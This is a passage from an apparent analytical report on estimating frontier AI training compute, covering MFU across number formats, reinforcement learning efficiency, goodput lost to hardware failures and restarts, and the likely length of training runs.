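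Dashboards often show a third quantity, the fraction of time a chip is doing any work. This can be close to 100% while MFU is 20%.

### Where the rest of the speed goes

Even a program that only multiplied large matrices would fall short of the peak rate. The data sheet gives the peak at the top clock speed, but a chip slows its clock when it reaches its power or temperature limit. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1.35 billion cycles a second, 74% of the maximum, during a long series of BF16 multiplications on an H100. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve in BF16, or 80% of the peak. If the operator caps power, as Meta did, the limit is even lower.

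Real training adds more losses, and communication between chips is often the largest. A big model does not fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange parameters and intermediate results. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Nvidia on GB300 systems, where each chip can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with others in its group of 72, but only 100 with chips outside it. Software can hide some of the communication delay by sending data during other calculations. When Fan and colleagues improved the timing of these transfers, three mixture-of-experts models trained 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as with an existing method on the same chips. MFU therefore depends partly on the quality of a developer's software, which outsiders cannot see.

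Memory causes two kinds of loss. Some steps need little arithmetic for each number they read, so the chip sits idle while data arrives from memory. If the memory is too small for all the intermediate results, the developer has to recompute some of them or spread the model over more chips, which adds communication between them.

One way to spread a model across chips is a pipeline, in which each group of chips handles some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The later groups are idle until the first piece of a batch reaches them, and the earlier groups are idle at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the idle fraction as (P − 1) / (P + M − 1), where P is the number of stages and M is the number of pieces in a batch. With 32 pieces, the chips are idle 18% of the time if there are 8 stages and 9% if there are 4. More elaborate schedules reduce this idle time.

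Most of these losses are larger in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, and all of them take up memory. Yan and colleagues found that sending tokens to the right experts and back can take up to 60% of training time without optimization. Sorting the tokens takes about another 9% of the time in each layer. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so the other chips have to wait for theirs to finish. Each expert also performs many small multiplications, which use a chip less efficiently than a few large ones. Matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3.

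### MFU and peak rate must use the same format

An MFU is meaningful only together with the peak rate used to calculate it. Suppose a developer reports an MFU of 40% for a BF16 run on H100s. Each chip then achieves 40% of the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 396 TFLOP/s. An analyst who expects the next run to use FP8 might keep the 40% and multiply it by the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which gives 792 TFLOP/s. For 100,000 H100s over 100 days, that would raise the compute estimate from 3.4e26 to 6.8e26 FLOP.

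The second figure assumes that FP8 doubles training speed, but measurements show a much smaller gain. When Yan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, each chip achieved 368 TFLOP/s, less than half what the analyst expected. On GB200s, switching from BF16 to FP8 raised the speed by 22%, from 857 to 1,048 TFLOP/s. MFU fell from 34% to 21% because the peak rate doubled.

The gain is small because FP8 mainly speeds up matrix multiplication. If matrix multiplication takes half of the running time and FP8 makes it twice as fast, the total time falls by only a quarter, a 1.33x speedup. Converting numbers between formats also takes time. On GB200s, once the arithmetic was faster, the CPUs could not send instructions quickly enough to keep the GPUs busy.

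NVFP4 follows the same pattern. Its peak rate is four times that of BF16, but *Quartet II* (2026) reports training speedups of 1.48 to 1.68 times for models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters on eight B200s, with larger models gaining more. Pedersen and colleagues observed a more extreme case in a pretraining run on 6,144 GB200s, which normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16. When the developers sometimes switched to BF16 alone to look for faults, the speed stayed about the same, and MFU rose because the peak rate in its denominator was lower.

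Published utilization figures do not always use the peak speed for the number format used in training. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training and serving systems, divides by the BF16 peak whatever format the chips use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports a "BF16 MFU" of 64% to 77% for NVFP4 training on 32 GB200s, which corresponds to 1,600–1,925 TFLOP/s, or 16–19% of the NVFP4 peak. Multiplying such figures by the BF16 peak gives the true speed, but using the NVFP4 peak in this case would give four times the true speed.

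The safest approach is to convert every published MFU into achieved TFLOP/s per chip before comparing or reusing it.

### What recent training achieves

The table does this for several tests from 2026. All of the FP8 rows come from Nvidia, which is better at tuning its chips than most of its customers and has an interest in showing them at their best.

| Model and chips | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of that format's peak | Share of BF16 peak |
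|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 368 | 19% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB200s | BF16 | 857 | 34% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB200s | FP8 | 1,048 | 21% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB300s | FP8 | 1,233 | 25% | 49% |
| Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model, 12,288 GB300s | FP8 | 1,060 | 21% | 42% |
| NVFP4 test, 32 GB200s | NVFP4 | 1,600–1,925 | 16–19% | 64–77% |

Yan and colleagues forced the software to send equal numbers of tokens to all experts, which real training does not guarantee. Fan and colleagues did not do this in their test on 12,288 chips, so their result is more realistic. They found that speed per chip fell only 2% between 4,096 and 12,288 chips when the amount of text in each batch grew in proportion. It fell 8% when they doubled the chips from 6,144 to 12,288 and kept the batch the same. A run on several hundred thousand chips would be far outside the range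 of these tests.

One finished model achieved a lower share of peak speed in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters. Its pretraining had an MFU of 21% while running steadily, measured against a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. The amortized figure was 18%, and a later stage called midtraining reached 13.7%. The word "amortized" suggests that the 18% already includes interruptions, in which case it needs no goodput factor.

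Pedersen and colleagues collected data on 608 training jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 chips, and their average MFU was 25% of the BF16 peak. MFU did not consistently rise or fall with job size. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while the nine largest averaged 14%. These were research jobs by 26 users, some of whom probably put little effort into tuning, so a developer's most expensive run should do better than the average.

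Pedersen and colleagues also found that training software can miscalculate MFU. They compared each job's reported MFU with an independent estimate from counters on the chips, and traced large disagreements to two errors in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. In one, a model compressed its data before passing it to the experts, but the software counted FLOP as if the experts worked at full size. A job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54%, which would have been among the highest in the fleet, but the corrected figure was 18%. The other error affected models that mix several types of layer, because the software counted every layer as the same type. It reported 24.5% for a job where the counters showed 15.6%.

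The two errors affected 82 of the 608 jobs. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.78 between the two measures, but that excludes these jobs. Including them lowers it to 0.53. An unusually high MFU for a model with a new architecture therefore deserves some suspicion, even if it comes from the developer's own logs.

The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported a much lower MFU of around 11% for xAI, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. This figure appears to cover all of xAI's roughly 500,000 chips, so chips that sat idle between experiments would pull it down. An estimate that already includes goodput and run share should not use it. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%.

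That remark fits the older evidence. In 2024, Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3, which it trained in BF16 on H100s. *Deep Ignorance* reached 56%, but on only 128 H100s, where communication is much easier. Epoch AI lists estimates from the early 2020s ranging from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

The evidence that MFU rises as software improves is weak. Epoch AI found an upward trend of 1.1× a year, but from only 22 models, and its 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2 includes no growth. Epoch AI left the trend out of its analysis of what drives training compute. The recent tests are another reason not to extend it. Software has improved, but developers have also moved to mixture-of-experts models and to number formats with higher peak rates, both of which lower MFU.

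### Why reinforcement learning achieves less

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, called rollouts, and updating the parameters. The updates resemble pretraining, but generation is much less efficient because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for each token.

In BF16, each parameter takes up 2 bytes and generating a token requires 2 FLOP per parameter, so the chip performs about 1 FLOP for every byte it reads. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* calculates that an H100 NVL must perform 214 FLOP per byte to reach its peak rate. A chip generating one text at a time therefore uses less than 0.5% of its peak and spends the rest of the time waiting for data from memory.

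The remedy is to generate many texts at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for all the texts. But each text has its own stored data about earlier tokens, which the chip must keep in memory and reread at every step. This limits how many texts it can handle together. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports an MFU of 3–10% for small audio models on one H100 with this method, compared with 0.1–0.3% without it.

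Uneven text lengths cause further losses. One attempt at a math problem may take a few hundred tokens and another tens of thousands. If the update has to wait for all of them, most chips sit idle while the last few texts finish. In the traces that *BatchGen* (2026) analyzes, finishing these last texts took 30–80% of generation time, during which at most half a text per chip was still in progress on average.

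Generation also takes most of the time. The share was 60–80% in *BatchGen* and nearly 70% in *EfficientRollout* (2026). In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a math model with responses limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with limits of 32,000 or above. As developers train models to reason for longer, average MFU should fall unless the software improves.

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by letting generation continue while the updates run, but the model then learns from texts that a slightly outdated version wrote. Reflection trained Beam this way. *TIDE* (2026) finds that idle and inefficient chip time accounts for 17–40% of chip-hours when the model learns only from its own latest attempts. Removing all of it would make training at most 1.7 times as fast, and generation would still depend on memory speed.

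Reported MFU can be higher than the average over a whole reinforcement learning run. *Planner-R1* (2025) points out that verl, a widely used framework for reinforcement learning, calculates MFU for the updates only. If updates take a fifth of the time at 30% MFU and generation takes the rest at 5%, the average is 10%, but verl would report 30%.

Direct measurements of MFU for a whole reinforcement learning run are rare, so analysts mostly rely on assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026) used an assumed range in the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate what two Chinese companies had spent on training. The main text gives the range as 5–20%, but the appendix gives 1–10%, as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution in their simulation. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, a roughly threefold difference that they do not explain.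 Both ranges refer mainly to the BF16 peak of the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

The estimate of Beam's reinforcement learning compute depends heavily on the assumed MFU. Beam's pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Reinforcement learning then ran for four weeks on 10,500 GB300s, which could have performed 6.4e25 FLOP in that time at full BF16 peak. At an MFU of 1%, reinforcement learning would have used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and at 20% almost four times as much.

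### Ranges to use in projections

For pretraining a large mixture-of-experts model, a defensible range is 20–50% of the BF16 peak, with a middle value of 35%. This equals 10–25% of the FP8 peak, the one to use with H100e, with a middle value of 17.5%. A GB200 would achieve 500–1,250 TFLOP/s. The bottom of the range matches Beam, and the top matches Nvidia's best FP8 result. The 35% middle value is a little below the 42% that Fan and colleagues reached on 12,288 chips, because a real run is longer and harder to tune than a test. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, but they chose a low range because of the H800's slower connections.

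The range covers both BF16 and FP8 training, because the choice between them changes the achieved speed by much less than a factor of two. NVFP4 could push the speed above the range, as it did in the test on 32 chips. But the run on 6,144 chips gained almost nothing from it, so a projection that relies on a large gain from 4-bit training is optimistic.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence supports 3–15% of the BF16 peak, or 1.5–7.5% of the FP8 peak. The low end applies if generation takes nearly all of the time and runs at the lowest MFU measured for the audio models. The high end requires efficient generation, and updates that take up a good part of the time and run about as efficiently as pretraining. A middle value of 7% lies where Denain and Wu's two ranges overlap. The 3–15% range is much less certain than the one for pretraining.

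With these middle values, a chip does five times as much countable arithmetic in an hour of pretraining as in an hour of reinforcement learning, so an estimate should treat the two stages separately. If a run divides its chip-hours equally between them, its average MFU is 21% of the BF16 peak, and reinforcement learning supplies only a sixth of the FLOP. A developer that shifts more of its cluster to reinforcement learning will report less training compute from the same number of chip-hours.

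## Time lost to failures and restarts

MFU measures how fast a run trains while it is working, but runs on tens of thousands of chips stop often. Goodput, the share of a run's time that produces lasting progress, accounts for these stops. A 100-day run with 85% goodput completes 85 days of training.

Developers have several names for this quantity. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) uses "effective training time" and gives this formula:

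effective training time = 1 − (start-up time + number of failures × recovery time) ÷ total time

Recovery lasts until the run is training on new data again, so repeated work counts as lost time.

### Why one failed chip can stop the whole run

Most large runs are synchronous. Each chip processes part of a batch, then the chips combine their results and update the parameters before any of them starts the next step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta on about 98,000 H100s in which a step took around 20 seconds. If one chip fails, the others cannot finish the step. They usually can't continue without it, because standard communication software fixes the list of participating chips at the start, so the operator has to restart the job.

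A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters and everything else the run needs to continue. After a failure, the run loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work, but each save can interrupt training.

Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart. Finding replacement chips took up to five minutes if the job gave back all its chips and requested a new set. Setting up the connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step could take several minutes because the software had to compile code and load data. A full restart on 98,000 chips took up to ten minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it.

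An operator can remove most of the first delay by keeping standby servers running and tested, and swapping them in when others fail. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that standby servers made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast in tests on 16,384 GPUs.

But a spare server is useful only once the operator knows which server to replace. At ByteDance, failures with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to locate. If a job hangs, a system that relies on logs may not detect the problem until a timeout after 30 or 60 minutes. Chips that produce wrong numbers without reporting an error are even harder to locate. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines. On a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers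 traced all 37 to seven servers, in investigations that took between several hours and several days.

Developers also stop runs on purpose. Of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months, 17% were manual restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly for this reason. Sometimes the engineers went back several steps to check that a change had not altered the results. An estimate of goodput based only on hardware failure rates would leave out the time lost to these interruptions.

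### Calculating the loss

Four quantities give a first estimate of the lost time. Let C be the time that training pauses to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints, M the average time between interruptions, and R the time a restart takes. Then

lost fraction ≈ C ÷ T + T ÷ (2M) + R ÷ M

The first term is the pause for each checkpoint as a share of the interval between checkpoints. The second is the work repeated after a failure. Failures happen once every M and are equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so each one destroys half an interval's work on average. The third is the time spent restarting, also once every M.

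A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their product does not depend on T, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2 × C × M)

With that interval, checkpoints and repeated work together take up √(2C ÷ M) of the run's time. The interval doesn't affect the third term, which depends only on how fast the run can restart.

If chips fail independently, doubling their number halves M. Developers therefore often give reliability in GPU-hours per interruption, and dividing that figure by the number of GPUs gives M. The table uses 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a figure from Meta discussed below. It also assumes a 5-second pause for each checkpoint and a 3-minute restart, both chosen for illustration.

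| GPUs in the run | Time between interruptions | Best checkpoint interval | Lost to checkpoints and repeated work | Lost to restarts | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 172 min | 5.4 min | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 56 min | 3.1 min | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 28 min | 2.2 min | 8% | 11% | 82% |
| 200,000 | 14 min | 1.5 min | 11% | 21% | 68% |

The last row is rough because the formula ignores failures that happen during a restart, but the pattern is right. Restart losses grow in proportion to the number of chips, while the other losses grow with its square root, so restarts matter most in the largest runs. The table understates restart losses because it holds the restart time constant, whereas Salpekar and colleagues found that it grows.

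Checkpoint losses can be much smaller than in the table. ByteDance saves a checkpoint after every step and keeps backup copies on other machines, chosen so that one failure is unlikely to destroy both the original and its backup. This slows training by less than 0.9%. With 20-second steps, a failure would destroy about 10 seconds of work on average.

### Meta's figures for Prometheus

The most useful recent disclosure is Meta's *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., October 2026), which reports more than 85% goodput for pretraining the Muse Wonder models and more than 90% for their reinforcement learning. The runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Later changes, including firmware fixes, raised the average to more than 54,000.

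A run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes at one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, or every 32 minutes at one per 54,000. To reach 85% goodput with stops every 28 minutes, it could lose at most 4.2 minutes per interruption, including repeated work and the pauses for checkpoints. That leaves about 3.8 minutes for the restart if the pauses are as short as ByteDance's, but only 2.1 minutes if each pause lasts 5 seconds.

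The ten-minute restart that Salpekar and colleagues measured would be far too slow, because it would limit goodput to 65% even if checkpoints took no time. A run on 42,000 GPUs, however, would have more than an hour between interruptions, so it could spend ten minutes on each and still reach 85%. Goodput of 85% is therefore more impressive on a run with more chips.

Lee and colleagues mention that a problem on one server can slow a job or stop it, and that both lower goodput. Some of the missing 15% may therefore come from slower training rather than downtime. Reinforcement learning has a higher figure, probably because many of its chips generate attempts independently, so one failure need not stop the rest.

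The chips seem to be about as reliable as they were in 2024. Meta trained Llama 3's largest model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, and Wan and colleagues cite its figure of one failure every 2.78 hours. That works out to 466 interruptions, or one per 46,000 GPU-hours or so. TweakTown's *Meta's huge 16,384 NVIDIA H100 AI GPU cluster* reports 419, but counts only unexpected failures. The other 47 were presumably planned. Counting only the unexpected ones gives one per 51,000 GPU-hours, so the choice of definition changes the result by about as much as the fixes changed Meta's figures for Prometheus.

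If reliability per chip is similar, a larger run is interrupted more often, so it must recover faster to maintain the same goodput. The Llama 3 run could have lost 25 minutes at every interruption and still had a goodput of 85%. A run on 100,000 of the Prometheus chips could lose only about a sixth as much, or roughly 4 minutes per interruption, for the same goodput.

### Continuing without the failed chips

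A run loses less time to a failure if most of its chips can keep training. Large runs often contain several complete copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over thousands of chips and training on different data. At the end of each step, the replicas combine their parameter updates. If a chip fails, the run can drop the replica running on it and continue with the others.

In the test by Salpekar and colleagues, each of 12 replicas had 8,192 GPUs. When they shut one down, the other 11 paused, then continued at full speed per chip. The failed replica restarted separately and copied the current parameters from a healthy replica's memory while the others kept training, so there was no need to go back to an old checkpoint. During the step in which it copied the parameters, it contributed a change of zero, so it matched the other replicas once they had all combined their changes.

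The pauses added up to about three minutes per failure. Salpekar and colleagues assumed one failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute repair. During each repair, the run would stop for three minutes and use 11 of its 12 replicas for the other seven. This gives a goodput of 80%, compared with 44% if every failure stopped all the chips for ten minutes.

Both numbers are calculations because the full-scale test was short and was run only once. The 44% leaves out repeated work, and counting it would lower the figure further. About half of the three-minute pause came from a software bug and a system for smoothing power use. Salpekar and colleagues fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the other delay. If the pause falls to 1.5 minutes, as they expect, the same calculation gives 88%.

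The assumed failure rate matters even more. One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is one per 30,000 GPU-hours, a higher rate than for either Llama 3 or Prometheus. It is also hard to reconcile with the 32,000-GPU job, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 83,000 GPU-hours per interruption, or one every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The table repeats the calculation for all three rates, keeping the three-minute pause and again ignoring repeated work.

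| Source of the failure rate | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs | Goodput if all chips stop | Goodput if one replica drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 min | 44% | 80% |
| Prometheus | 28 min | 65% | 87% |
| 32,000-GPU job | 50 min | 80% | 93% |

The 87% is close to what Meta reported for pretraining Muse Wonder. That could be a coincidence, but it shows that more than 85% is plausible on 100,000 GPUs without dramatically better hardware.

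While a replica is missing, each step trains on less data, which could in principle harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, with models of 3 billion active parameters, and found no noticeable difference by the end of training, even when they removed three replicas at once. They concede that the result of such a small test may not hold at full scale. Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica has to hold the whole model in memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

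Google uses a similar approach. According to its report on Gemini 2.5, which Salpekar and colleagues quote, training continues automatically on fewer groups of Google's TPU chips after a local failure.

A method like this will be necessary if single runs keep growing. Lee and colleagues expect Prometheus to reach about a million GPUs working in lockstep. At 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a failure would interrupt a run of that size about every 3.2 minutes. Even the three-minute pause would use up nearly all the time, so the run would need more reliable hardware or a way to handle failures with hardly any pause.

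### Smaller runs do better

The highest goodput figures come from smaller runs. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, and Meta's 32,000-GPU job achieved 95–97%. With one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, Meta's job would have stopped every 2.6 hours. A loss of 3–5% then corresponds to 5 to 8 minutes per interruption, which is a believable restart time for a cluster of this size.

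Companies choose which figures to publish and have little reason to announce a low goodput, such as 70%, so the published figures are probably more representative of well-run jobs than of average ones.

### How to avoid counting the same loss twice

Multiplying by goodput counts downtime twice if the MFU already includes it, as Beam's amortized 18% seems to. If interruptions explain the whole gap between that figure and the steady 21%, Beam's goodput was 86%, and multiplying the 18% by 0.86 would underestimate the compute by 14%.

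Pedersen and colleagues mention an internal review at Nvidia in which training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, when 35–50% would be healthy. Both poorly tuned jobs and stopped jobs can lower a fleet-wide average like this, so it should not also be multiplied by a goodput factor unless it covers only active training.

The low MFU range for reinforcement learning already accounts for the time chips spend waiting for the last few long texts, so this waiting should not also reduce goodput.

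Spare chips can cause the opposite mistake, where a loss is left out. They are part of the cluster's announced size but do no training, and a run's goodput normally covers only the chips assigned to it. Suppose a developer trains on 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and keeps eight as spares. Then 11% of the announced chips are not working on the run, even if its goodput is perfect. With a goodput of 0.85, the cluster would deliver only 76% of what its chip count suggests. A projection should correct for spares only once, by excluding them from the number of working chips.

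Maintenance takes more chips out of service. Meta updates its clusters by continuously cycling through them, shutting down a small group of servers at a time, and holds some capacity in reserve for failures. An analyst who estimates run share from how a developer's chips were used may have already excluded the chips under maintenance or in reserve.

### How much goodput changes a projection

For a large, well-run pretraining job, a reasonable range for the fraction of time not lost to failures and restarts is 0.80 to 0.97. The low end comes from the calculation for 100,000 GPUs with frequent failures, and the high end is ByteDance's best result. The range spans a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.5 for pretraining MFU. In the example of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at an MFU of 40%, applying this range reduces the estimate from 3.4e26 FLOP to between 2.7e26 and 3.3e26.

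For a run on around 100,000 chips, 0.85 to 0.90 is a sensible central estimate given Meta's results, and values above 0.95 are hard to justify. A synchronous run that restarts every chip after each failure could fall well below 0.80, but a developer losing half its time that way would have a strong incentive to use fewer chips or change its software.

All of this assumes a fixed run length. If the developer instead fixes the number of training tokens, lower goodput delays the model but doesn't change its training compute.

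## How long the run lasts

Most projections assume that a training run lasts 90 to 100 days, about the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4. Epoch AI's trend for frontier models implies that runs should be much longer by now, but few of the run lengths disclosed since 2023 fit that trend.

### The trend, and the plateau inside it

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, studied 38 language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Run length grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). They also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

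Longer runs have been a large source of compute growth. Epoch AI finds that since 2018 hardware speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Because these factors multiply, Epoch AI compares their logarithms, and by that measure training time accounts for about a third of the growth. In newer figures, training time grows 1.4-fold a year and total compute fivefold, so training time accounts for only about a fifth.

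If runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8× a year, but would have grown only 3.2× a year if every run had lasted exactly one year.

Data on individual models suggest training runs may have already stopped getting longer. The table's figures come from *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024). It includes every model from that source trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, plus three earlier ones for comparison.

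| Model | Published | Run length | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1e23 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 38 days | 6.3e23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5e24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1e25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0e25 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 days | 1.1e25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 days | 1.8e25 |
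| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8e25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5e26 |

Run length rose sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then stayed between 89 and 104 days for two years. If it had kept growing 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days. Instead, xAI trained Grok 3 in slightly less time than GPT-4 took, using 17 times as much compute, so all of that increase came from the hardware. A single growth rate fitted to the whole period does not show this plateau. Emberson and Edelman's trend, extended to December 2026, implies runs of about seven and a half months.

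### Why very long runs stop paying

The nine-month limit comes from an argument in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). In that argument, a developer has a fixed budget and release date and must decide when to buy chips and start training. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits the developer to older chips and training methods, so a rival who starts later with better ones may have a better model on the same release date.

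Let L be the run length in years and g the rate at which hardware and methods improve. A run that starts L years before the release date uses technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than what is available on that date. Its useful output is therefore proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The derivative is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero at L = 1/g. For each year added, a small extension of the run raises training time by a fraction 1/L and lowers the quality of everything the run uses by a fraction g. The gain is larger than the loss only when L is below 1/g.

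The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. A best length of exactly nine months, or 0.75 years, corresponds to g = 1.33 and an improvement of 3.8× a year. Emberson and Edelman used 1.35× a year for hardware price-performance and 3× for methods, which multiply to 4.05× and give a best length of 8.6 months. The estimate for methods is the less certain of the two, with an interval from 2× to 6×. The table shows how much it changes the best length.

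| Improvement in methods | Combined with hardware at 1.35× | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35× a year | 40 months |
| 2× a year | 2.7× | 12.1 months |
| 3× a year | 4.05× | 8.6 months |
| 4× a year | 5.4× | 7.1 months |
| 6× a year | 8.1× | 5.7 months |
| 10× a year | 13.5× | 4.6 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, between roughly 3× and 4× a year. The highest is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Progress could be faster now. In September 2026 the startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its pretraining methods needed less than a tenth of the compute of the leading open-weight models. Magic didn't say how long it took to build that advantage, so the figure isn't a yearly rate, but a developer who expected gains of that size every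 year would want runs shorter than five months.

If a developer can only use the chips it had at the start of a run, a growing budget is another reason to delay starting. In this case, Sevilla and colleagues get 6.5 months with their 2022 growth rates. If the developer can add new chips partway through, that reason mostly disappears, because it gets the extra hardware anyway. Emberson and Edelman left budgets out for this reason.

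However, leaving them out has some effect on the result. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which new chips join the run but the methods stay as they were at the start. Much of the compute then comes from late-arriving chips that still use the old methods. The best length is 10.2 months with the 2022 rates. Putting Emberson and Edelman's rates for hardware and methods into the same equation gives 6.6 months.

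### What belongs in g when the aim is raw FLOP

Better methods make each FLOP more useful but don't increase the number of FLOP. If developers only wanted to perform as many operations as possible by a certain date, the best run length would depend on hardware alone, or on hardware and budget if chips couldn't be added during the run. With hardware alone, the best length is 40 months. The nine-month limit exists because developers want capable models. A forecaster can use it to cap run length but should not then multiply the FLOP by an allowance for better methods, because the result would be "effective compute" rather than training compute.

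Waiting doesn't improve the chips in an announced cluster once the developer has bought them, so g includes only improvements in methods. If methods improve 3× a year, the best run length is 10.9 months.

The curve is also quite flat near its peak. With Emberson and Edelman's rates, a developer with a fixed release date who starts later and trains for six months, rather than the formula's optimum of 8.6, gets 94% of the useful output. A 100-day run gets 71%. The formula is therefore a better guide to which runs are too long than to the length developers will choose.

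There is direct evidence that developers don't choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written during a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the argument on 95 training runs. The average run used a GPU model that was 2.5 years old, which roughly doubled the cost of its compute. If developers were trading hardware quality for run length, longer runs would tend to use worse hardware, but they did not. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a start by a few weeks usually gains nothing. The formula also charges the whole chip purchase to one model, but developers keep their chips after a run ends, so short runs on many chips are cheaper than it implies.

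According to the post, most of the upper limits are still plausible. Commenting later on the post, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

### Where the 100-day convention comes from

*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, June 2024) says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. It calculates that 100,000 H100s could repeat that training in four days, or supply about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days. The calculation assumes an MFU of 35% in FP8, twice the middle value that recent tests support. Other analysts have since used 100 days as well, partly because it makes a new cluster easy to compare with GPT-4's.

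OpenAI may not have deliberately chosen the length of GPT-4's run. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the 2023 test's author that OpenAI had changed hardware midway, which made the run longer. This account is secondhand, but it is a reason not to treat 95 days as a length that OpenAI calculated to be optimal.

The convention has lasted mainly because it kept matching later runs. A run of about three months also suits the way people develop models. Patel and Wong (2023) argued in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that hardware limits the largest companies' training runs and money hardly does, because a run must finish soon enough for people to learn from the result and change the design.

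### Reasons for shorter and longer runs

Competition and the risk of failure both favor short runs. A model that arrives four months late may face a better rival, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that bugs can force a developer to throw away a half-finished run. They add that uncertainty about future hardware and methods is a reason not to tie up capital for long. A developer that trains for 100 days can try three designs in the time another developer takes to finish one 300-day run.

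A run can also end because it has used all the data planned for it. If the developer has fixed the number of tokens, more chips shorten the run without changing its training compute. A run that takes 90 days to process its data would take about nine days on ten times as many chips, if each chip worked as fast as before. A forecaster who multiplies a much larger cluster's capacity by 100 days is assuming that the developer will use all the extra compute, either on a larger model or on more data.

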